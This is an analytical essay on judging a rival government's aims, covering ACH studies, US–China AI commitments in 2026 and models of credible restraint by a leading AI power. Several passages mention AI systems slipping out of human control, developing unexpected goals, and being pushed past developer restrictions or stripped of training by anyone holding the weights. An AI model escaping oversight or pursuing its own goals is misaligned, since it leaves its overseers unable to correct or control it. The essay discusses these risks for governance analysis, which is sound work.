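Heuer's example uses invented evidence about a real question, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam had no value as evidence, because he might say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents had some value, because they were more likely if he was planning an attack.

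He also distinguishes unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. Deception is usually unproven, since an analyst should not expect to find evidence of a well-planned deception early on. In July 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no current plans to develop nuclear weapons and that nothing showed it had decided on a test. Fuhrmann points out that work toward a test was already under way. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

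Experiments offer little support for the claim that ACH improves judgment. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial in which half of 50 intelligence analysts received training in ACH and had to use it. All 50 then weighed four hypotheses against 12 items of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent. Both groups gave mutually exclusive hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, and the trained analysts exceeded 100 percent by more. But 80 percent of the untrained analysts drew up a table like the one used in ACH on their own, so the trial partly compared ACH with a similar method.

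In a more realistic task, Karvetski and Mandel (2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*) asked 227 people to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using informants of uneven reliability and reports phrased in words such as "likely". Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve the consistency of their judgments on any measure. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An observer can make the same mistake by counting a rival's related friendly acts as separate evidence.

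Heuer mainly wanted to stop analysts from favoring evidence for what they already believed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different layouts. Heuer's layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not reduce this bias, but a table with hypotheses in rows did. When the researchers tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most did not show the bias.

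Results from legal settings are similar. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman et al., 2021) found that law students looked for evidence that might clear a suspect whether or not they had learned ACH, and that those who had learned it did not apply it properly. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people with knowledge of the field acted as expert witnesses for one side or for the court. Those working for the defense gave more weight to evidence that undermined the accuser's statement than those working for the accuser's lawyers did, and using ACH made no significant difference.

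None of these experiments involved a rival government trying to hide its aims. The trial with 50 analysts also supplied the hypotheses, so it did not test whether analysts would generate them well, the part of the method most likely to help someone who has overlooked a possible motive. ACH leaves a written record that a colleague can check, a benefit that accuracy scores do not measure. Still, the results are reason to treat ACH as a way to organize an argument rather than a source of answers.

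Counting the evidence against each hypothesis is the riskiest step. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence each had a 40 percent chance of appearing if a rival was sincere. If it was insincere, two had a 90 percent chance and the third only 1 percent. An analyst who marked everything below 50 percent as inconsistent would count three marks against sincerity and one against insincerity, and conclude that the rival was probably insincere. But multiplying the chances gives 6.4 percent for sincerity and 0.8 percent for insincerity, so the evidence favors sincerity by about eight to one. Heuer warned that the count gives only a rough ranking, and suggested that analysts could instead write a probability in each box, which is what Bayes's rule requires.

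### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

All of these tests infer aims from behavior, and there is a limit to what they can establish, even with unlimited evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved such a limit for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They described a person as a set of goals and a planner, which turns those goals into actions with all its skill and bias, and an observer sees only the actions.

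Any behavior can be explained by any set of goals, given some assumption about how goals lead to actions. A country that builds warships may want war and plan well, or want peace and plan very badly. For every explanation, there is also another in which the country has the opposite goals and always chooses the action that serves them worst. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same actions in every situation, and watching the country for longer cannot show which is right.

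The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this also fails. An explanation that reverses both the country's goals and the way it pursues them is almost as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations, such as that the country has no goals and just does whatever it does, are simpler than any sensible one. A believable explanation has to describe real goals and real biases, which takes longer. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language that favored the sensible explanation.

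To learn more, an observer has to assume something about how the rival reasons, and observation alone cannot supply that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Nobody seriously believes that a government always acts against its own wishes, but smaller errors about a rival's reasoning are harder to rule out and do more harm.

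President Bush wondered why Saddam would risk a war if he had nothing to hide. Taking that risk suggested hidden weapons only if Saddam had judged the danger correctly. He did not expect an invasion, so his behavior also fit a leader with no weapons.

Screening offers also depend on an assumption about how the rival makes decisions. Refusing the free verified deal identifies a rival as the win type only if it compares its prospects in the way assumed in the table. A restraint type would also refuse if its leaders were convinced that every inspector was a spy. An observer can't remove the assumption but can check whether changing it changes the conclusion. If the rival's conduct implies the same aim whether its leaders are calm and calculating or frightened and badly informed, the conclusion is fairly safe. If the implied aim changes, the observer needs to learn more about the leaders before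 inferring the rival's aim from its conduct.

### A checklist

1. Before looking at the evidence, list the aims that could lie behind the commitment, including deception and at least one aim that is neither fully honest nor fully hostile.
2. For each piece of evidence, estimate how probable it would be under each aim, and set aside anything equally probable under all of them.
3. Ask what the rival expects to happen without the commitment. Give little weight to support for a pause from an actor that is behind.
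4. Make an offer that rivals with different aims would answer differently, and count an acceptance only when the rival starts to act on it.
5. Proceed in steps of equal size, and check each one before taking the next.
6. In the rival's record, look for promises that were hard to keep and for conduct it did not expect anyone to see.
7. Write down what the conclusion assumes about how the rival's leaders reason, and find out whether it survives a different assumption.
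8. Compare the doubt that remains with the cost of being wrong in each direction. If inspections can catch a breach in time, it may be possible to act without knowing the rival's aims.

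## What do the United States and China read into each other's AI commitments?

The American and Chinese governments have both promised to keep AI under human control, but each suspects the other of wanting something else. Many American officials think China wants to overtake the United States and would use an agreement to catch up, while many Chinese officials think the United States wants to use one to hold China back. In the terms of the technology race, Washington mostly fears a win type and Beijing mostly fears a blocking type. The two promises are nearly identical, so to judge each government's objectives, an observer has to look at how it spends money, what it refuses and what it tells its own officials.

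### Is China racing?

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at most mental tasks. He said they want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services, which is the purpose of both a 2017 national plan and a newer program called AI Plus. Robots and other machines that act in the physical world are a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* similarly contrasts China's strategy of long-term development with American companies' pursuit of superintelligence.

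Spending figures seem to support this view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But spending might look the same if Beijing badly wanted AGI and couldn't get the chips for it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Chan attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficiency and practical uses partly to a shortage of computing power and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities, but he does not try to separate the two.

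Suppose 80 percent of governments that prefer economy-wide use would spend as China does now, and 60 percent of those that want AGI but lack chips would do the same. An observer who started with even odds should then be only 57 percent sure that China prefers economy-wide use.

Chinese companies' open release of their models is somewhat better evidence. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Xi has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A government that expected the first AGI to bring decisive power would have reason to stop its companies from publishing their best work. Still, a country several months behind gives the leader little by publishing, and it gains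 users abroad.

The two readings will be easier to tell apart if chips stop being the main constraint. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and that Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 within a year or two. Chan's reading becomes more likely if the state steers most of the new computing power to factories, hospitals and robots, and the hawks' reading becomes more likely if it gives most of it to a few laboratories training ever larger models.

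The American intelligence agencies take a darker view of China's aims. Their March 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment* judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This contradicts Chan less than it seems to, because a country can become the most influential AI power by supplying the world with cheap models and filling its own factories with robots, and Chan describes China as doing both. He thinks it is running several AI races at once. So a hawk who says China is racing and a skeptic who denies it may agree about everything Beijing has done so far and disagree only about which race it cares about.

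The best American response depends on China's actual goal. If China mainly wants to use AI widely, an American race to build superintelligence does little to help the United States compete, and Chan recommends paying more attention to energy supply, open models and basic research. If China is pursuing superintelligence, the United States could lose its lead in the most important area by focusing only on those things.

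### What companies want and what governments want

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than Chinese policymakers. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Chinese lab leaders now speak freely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

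Such talk helps a company attract investors and researchers, so it is weak evidence of what the company wants and weaker evidence of what the state wants. Even if the Communist Party can direct any Chinese company, it may tolerate a goal it doesn't share, especially when companies with that goal also produce the cheap and useful models it does want.

A few days before the slowdown calls of September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use the method, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Even if the charge is entirely true, it is weak evidence of the developers' aims, because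 a company that wants a cheap customer-service model has as much reason to copy a better model as a company that wants AGI.

For some purposes, the Chinese government's intentions hardly matter. If Zhipu built a system that could improve itself, Beijing would have access to it, whatever the 2017 plan aimed to do. An American official may reasonably prepare for that possibility while believing that the Chinese government isn't racing. The official would be wrong only to treat this preparation as proof of the government's aims.

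American companies helped spread the belief that China is racing. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of a Chinese victory in an essay against AI safety regulation. The claim isn't false just because these companies benefit from it, but an official who hears it from five of them should not count it as five independent reports.

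Chinese observers face the same difficulty in interpreting American statements. In 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman, who quote both, judged at the end of that year that neither had much influence on American military and industrial policy, and that the prevailing aim in Washington was still to keep a general technological lead. A Chinese analyst who read only the boldest American statements would have concluded that the government was already racing to superintelligence.

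### How Beijing reads the chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. The first broad export controls followed in October. According to Chan, these controls and the earlier restrictions on Huawei shocked the Chinese party and state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority.

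When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, the Americans wanted to discuss the technology's dangers, but the Chinese delegates turned to export controls. China might have done this because it didn't care about AI risk and wanted only to end the controls, or because it did care but thought the controls were the main obstacle to working with Washington. Sullivan has said that Beijing sees proposed limits on AI as a trap. That suspicion is understandable, because a limit that held both countries at their current levels would keep China behind the United States.

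Chinese officials have used similar language since. In January 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Washington was abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China", according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed "hegemonic coercion" and the technology contest between great powers among six categories of threat to China, the consultancy Trivium China (2026) reported. Chen was writing in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, whose readers are mostly Chinese officials, so it is more likely that he meant it, though a security minister also has reason to stress threats. He has also called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent AI risks, so an official can both distrust the United States and worry about the technology.

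Beijing is right that the controls are meant to block something. Chan, who supports them, told Congress that the United States must keep its technology from helping China's military and keep its lead in the most advanced models. It is unclear how much Washington wants to block. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that, in the week of the November 2026 summit, Trump suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He later said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

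A government that wanted to keep China from having powerful AI at all would not plan such sales. They fit better with a government that wants to stay a few years ahead, which is closer to the win type than to the blocking type. The distinction may not comfort Beijing, but it affects what Washington might sign, because a win type confident of its lead would refuse even a verified halt.

Trump's cabinet is divided over selling American chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as in favor and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish. As with the zero option, a foreign observer looking for a single American aim will not find one.

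The controls and China's reaction also reinforce each other. Washington restricted chips to slow a possible rival, and Beijing responded with a national effort to make its own chips. American hawks can take that effort as a sign of racing, and their calls for tighter controls then confirm what Beijing already believed. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said that both governments want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". This security dilemma could continue even if neither side wanted to dominate the other.

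### Beijing's answers to the slowdown calls

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a global AI slowdown. In it he also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside the country, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States and the world. The next day the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

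The foreign ministry's reply was milder than the newspaper's. On September 14 a Reuters reporter told Guo that Amodei and other American company leaders had called for a slowdown, and that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo answered that everyone should work together on open and inclusive AI. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it.

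An English-speaking reader could take this as a refusal to slow down, and assume the fear-mongering refers to talk of AI danger. The Chinese report for the state broadcaster CCTV, 朱 and 王 (2026), *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, suggests another reading. In it, Guo speaks of "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and the reporters say the question was about American AI companies calling China's development a threat, without mentioning a slowdown. Guo was therefore probably objecting to the claim that China is dangerous, and may not have been answering the proposal to slow down.

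Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify and to explain how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. The reply appears in the next day's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. Guo said the incredible speed of AI development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He said nothing specific about biological weapons and did not say whether China would slow down. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

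China's preference for the UN is consistent with more than one aim. Many governments there are sympathetic to China, and it has no seat in the smaller groups that Washington organizes with its allies. UN talks are also slow, which would suit a government that wanted more time.

The angry first reactions should have changed an American's view of Chinese aims only slightly. Amodei's essay paired a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and almost any Chinese government would have objected to that combination. Lee described Beijing as asking what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Suppose that 90 percent of Chinese governments that wanted restraint would have objected, and 97 percent of those that wanted to win. An observer who had put the chance that Beijing wanted restraint at 50 percent should then have lowered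 it to 48. To learn more, someone would have had to propose a slowdown without the chip restrictions, or with a promise to relax them in return for inspections.

### Three promises about control

Both governments made one promise well before the press conferences and have gone further since. The table shows how a sincere government, a stalling one and a blocking one might have behaved each time.

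| Commitment | Sincere | Stalling | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agrees, then explains which systems are covered | Agrees and leaves the terms vague | Agrees, then seeks terms that mainly limit the rival |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Appoints staff and reports its own accidents | Holds meetings and reports little | Uses meetings to attack the rival's policies or study its weaknesses |
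| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Puts them in writing and sets a date | Praises them and postpones the details | Proposes limits on whatever the rival does best |

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had to give anything up, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. All three types would have agreed, so the agreement provides almost no evidence about either side's wider aims.

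The harder cases are those the Lima promise doesn't quite cover. A program that warns a president of incoming missiles leaves the decision to a human but may largely determine it. A government that volunteered rules for such programs would reveal more about its objectives than one that repeated the Lima wording. Checking compliance would be difficult, because inspectors would have to see how a nuclear power receives warnings and gives orders, which is among its most valuable secrets.

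Trump and Xi met near Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The United States also announced a regular dialogue with China. Like the statement in Lima, the channel demands little at first. It becomes a useful test of each side's intentions after the first serious accident, when a government has to choose between warning its rival and hiding an embarrassing failure.

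Suppose 60 percent of sincere governments and 15 percent of stalling ones would report an AI accident. An observer who began 50 percent confident that a government was sincere would become 80 percent confident after one honest report, but only 32 percent confident if the government stayed silent about a known accident. Silence would reveal very little if nobody outside knew of an accident. The Geneva talks are a reason not to treat participation in the dialogue as proof of sincerity, since a delegation can attend every meeting and spend the time on export controls.

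Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Trump said that day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details. Trump's statements are compatible, because a president can reject worldwide rules and still want a private arrangement with the other main power.

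Bessent, who had been in Shenzhen, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise is much broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's record is short and adds little, jacquesthibs notes, and the White House had not published one when CNA wrote its account.

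A remark at a press conference is easier to abandon than a signed text, because the other side can't hold anyone to its wording. The guardrails could still be unwritten for an innocent reason, such as officials not yet having negotiated the details. If half of sincere governments and 80 percent of stalling ones would leave a new promise unwritten for a few weeks, an observer who saw a 50 percent chance of sincerity should lower it to 38 percent. That estimate should keep falling the longer the guardrails remain unwritten, because fewer sincere governments would still be waiting.

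Each government needs a separate estimate. Trump announced the guardrails, and Xi did not use the word in any published account. Trump also had a domestic audience. He had just lost ground in the midterm elections and had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a series of technical outages. Xi may have nodded at a vague idea that Trump then presented as an agreement. In that case, the missing text reflects a misunderstanding rather than bad faith on either side.

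Even a sincere promise might not outlast Trump's influence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the president now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That remark should worry a Chinese official planning for the next ten years more than it reassures them, since Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies to any American president.

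Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington gave Beijing another reason for doubt when the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centers in third countries. A stalling or blocking government would have done this, but a sincere one might have too, to keep its position until it had a verified agreement. Beijing's drive to make its own chips can be read in the same two ways. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's record of the meeting, so neither leader publicly tied the promises about AI to the dispute most likely to undo them.

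### The *Qiushi* essay

On the day the Commerce Department acted, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals, which could even threaten human survival.

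Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called one sentence in a long journal essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Others may read the sentence as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It comes after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

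A government's warning to its own officials is better evidence of its views than a warning to a rival, because it may change how the officials behave. A government that meant to win whatever the danger would have reason to avoid telling its own side that the technology might kill everyone. If a government that took the danger seriously was twice as likely to print the passage as one that didn't, an observer who saw a 30 percent chance that China took it seriously should raise that to 46 percent. The essay's publication three days before a summit, in a journal that foreign governments follow closely, weakens this evidence a little.

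Even strong evidence of this kind would show only what Chinese leaders believe. Amodei has warned about AI for years while running a company that builds it. A government convinced that an intelligence explosion is coming may want to prevent it, or to be the one in control when it happens.

The essay's remedies could also fit several motives. A sincere government would call for firm limits, and Qing Yuan does ask for red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to stay under human control. A stalling government would favor a slow process. Qing Yuan complains that talks on a single global standard often take years, but wants a leading role for the UN, reasonable room for industry to experiment, and no single model of regulation. A blocking government would use the danger to attack its rival's advantages. Qing Yuan says that repeated export controls by unnamed countries destroy trust and hold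 up cooperation on military AI, but does not ask anyone to slow down.

Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and moving on to harder ones later. Kydd's sequence of treaties works the same way and has the same weakness. Any government, whatever its aims, would willingly share flood forecasts, so cooperation on floods is no evidence of how it would treat a self-improving model. Washington could learn more by accepting the easy projects on condition that talks on frontier models begin by a fixed date. A government that wanted to gain time would have more reason to refuse the date than one that wanted to build trust.

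### Is the race a trust dilemma?

If the Chinese leadership shares Qing Yuan's fear, Katzke and Futerman's claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma becomes more relevant. In a prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Those who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country with these beliefs should fear the race itself.

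A country that tried to build superintelligence first would face three dangers. A rival that foresaw the military advantage might attack its data centers or chip factories before the project was complete. The developer might lose control of a system assumed to be able to defeat any army. The few people who controlled the system could also use it to seize power at home. A country can escape the first danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't detect the project, or believe they can win themselves. If the Chinese leadership doesn't understand what is at stake, it isn't racing for superintelligence, and the usual American reason for racing disappears.

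In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections or better knowledge of Chinese aims lowered that 20 percent to 5, it would hold back, even though its objective hadn't changed. By overestimating China's interest in superintelligence, it would start a race it didn't want.

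The main objection is that one side may prefer winning to mutual restraint, as a government would if it were confident that it could control a superintelligence and would use the power well. For such a government the race is a prisoners' dilemma, and reassurance from the rival only makes winning easier. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins seems to fit this view, though his later worry that AI may be "too super" doesn't. Katzke and Futerman answer that winning is more dangerous than it looks, but this will persuade only a government that accepts the three dangers they describe.

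The objection has force even if neither government is the win type, because each has to consider that the other might be. The threshold in Katzke and Futerman's model is only one in nine because they treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a race. A government that dreaded being at its rival's mercy might score being left behind at −50. It would then hold back only if it was more than 86 percent sure the other side would too, and neither Washington nor Beijing is anywhere near that sure.

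Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might also end in war or in a system nobody controls, so its value should fall as well. If a race were worth −40, being left behind −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the confidence a government needs that its rival will stop would drop to about 56 percent. The two governments would have to trust each other and agree on how deadly the race is before either could safely stop.

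The China that Chan describes would not fit this model. If its leaders wanted robots and cheap software and had no plans for superintelligence, they would give up nothing by promising not to build it, and Washington would learn little from the promise. They might also refuse to let inspectors into data centers that served their factories and hospitals, and Washington could easily take the refusal as proof that China was racing.

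## Could a country that leads in AI convince rivals that it would not exploit its lead?

If one country pulled far ahead in AI, its rivals would have to decide whether to believe its promises about how it would use the lead. Patell and Guest examine this problem for the United States, which they think has some chance of acquiring very powerful AI well before anyone else.

The worst case for a rival is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can get what it wants in every contest for power and keep that position indefinitely. AI might provide this by designing new weapons or finding a way to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could fire them. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean exploiting such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean deciding not to do so, even when it would be easy.

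A rival that expects the leader to exploit its advantage has reason to act before the advantage arrives, like the declining state in Fearon's model, even if the leader means no harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would meet any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimated a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse. Together these estimates imply a chance of about 42 percent that China would both expect this loss and cause such a delay.

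In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself faster and faster.

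### Two problems with promising restraint

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A signal that requires a large sacrifice today may seem to require only a small one once a country has gained a decisive advantage. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 5 percent of its economy if it broke its promise. If AI then made the economy ten times larger, the forfeit would equal only half a percent of the economy, while the gain from breaking the promise would have grown.

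The usual penalties for breaking a promise would also weaken. Audience costs are already doubtful for promises of restraint, and American voters would have even less reason to punish their government if the United States gained by breaking its word. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that grew rich peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

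The second difficulty is the type shift problem. Most models of signaling assume that a state's type stays fixed, but elections replace leaders, and the same leaders may want more once they have the power to get it. A rival could therefore believe that the current president is sincere and still fear what a president with overwhelming power would do. No official has ever held such power, so past conduct is a poor guide to how one would use it.

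### A model of the promise

Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's games to this situation. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It promises not to exploit its future advantage and accepts a penalty, *m*, if it breaks the promise. The rival sees the penalty and then either starts a preventive war or waits. If it waits, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

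Each side loses *c* in a war. Exploiting the lead is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If the leader exploits its lead, the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than it would lose in a war. The table uses the invented values *c* = 10, *V*<sub>D</sub> = 100 and *V*<sub>B</sub> = 50.

| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
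| Rival starts a war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rival waits, leader exploits | −*m* | 100 − *m* | −50 |
| Rival waits, leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once it has the advantage, the aggressive leader gets 100 − *m* from exploiting it and 0 from keeping its promise. It keeps its promise only if the penalty *m* is at least 100, or in general if *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*. If the penalty is that large, the rival can safely wait, even if it is almost certain that the leader is aggressive.

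If the penalty is only 30, the aggressive leader breaks its promise and gains 70 overall. If the rival waits, its expected loss is then 50 multiplied by the chance that the leader is aggressive. If it fights, it loses 10, so it waits only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the leader is restrained.

A large enough penalty for breaking the promise makes it reliable but doesn't reveal what the leader wants. An aggressive leader that refuses to promise gets a war and loses 10, while one that promises gets at least 0, so aggressive and restrained leaders both promise. Sunk costs don't distinguish them either, since a restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war and an aggressive one as much as 110.

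The one exception is that an aggressive leader might fear leaving its advantage unused, because the rival could catch up. Suppose it would lose 15 this way, and the penalty is 120. It would then lose 15 if it promised and kept its word, and 20 if it promised and cheated. It would lose only 10 in a war, so it refuses to promise, and the rival can identify a restrained leader by its willingness to sign.

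The appendix also models type shift, in which a restrained leader becomes aggressive before the advantage arrives. If the probability of this is *p*, the rival waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 20 percent here. This limit matters only if the penalty would not deter the changed leader. A penalty of 100 would still restrain a government that turns aggressive after signing if it values dominance at no more than 100, but it would not deter a later government that values dominance at 300.

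### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest describe increasingly ambitious measures. Some give a rival evidence about American aims, and others make exploiting the advantage less worthwhile for the United States. The strongest, which they call foreclosure guarantees, would make exploitation difficult or impossible. These would work even if the rival assumed American leaders had the worst intentions.

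| Measure | Evidence of aims | Penalty for exploiting | Removes the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular talks | Weak | Small | No |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Weak | None | No |
| Respect for sovereignty written into AI systems | Some | Small | Only if the systems always complied |
| Stronger oversight by Congress | Some | Moderate | No |
| Escrow | Weak | Large, if the stake is large | No |
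| Active shields | Some | None | For the weapons covered |
| Automatic degradation | Weak | Large, if the trigger works | No |

Private assurances prove little, because a country that planned to exploit its lead could give them too. But Patell and Guest think that regular meetings would help with a rival's worry that American aims might change, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about those aims. Washington could also learn from the meetings that a rival was considering preventive action.

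Developers publish model specifications, which describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Developers could add a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do, for example in the UN Charter. A system that always refused to help overthrow a foreign government could not be used that way.

Current training methods can't guarantee that a country's AI systems won't be used to exploit its lead. Users can often get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training. A rival would need to know that the systems it could inspect had limits against such use and that there were no secret systems without them. Confirming this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

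Even an AI system that refused to design weapons might invent something in ordinary research that the military could use. It might also help build a successor without that restriction. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to create an unrestricted successor, but a rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous if it turned out to be bad. Patell and Guest also consider controls built into AI chips, but these may take several years to develop.

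Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without Congress's approval must report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. In 2011, the government argued that the time limit did not apply to its air strikes in Libya because they did not amount to "hostilities".

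New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to a few congressional leaders and keep renewing the restriction. Closing these gaps would make an attack politically harder, though rivals might also take it as a sign that the United States expected to have new weapons soon.

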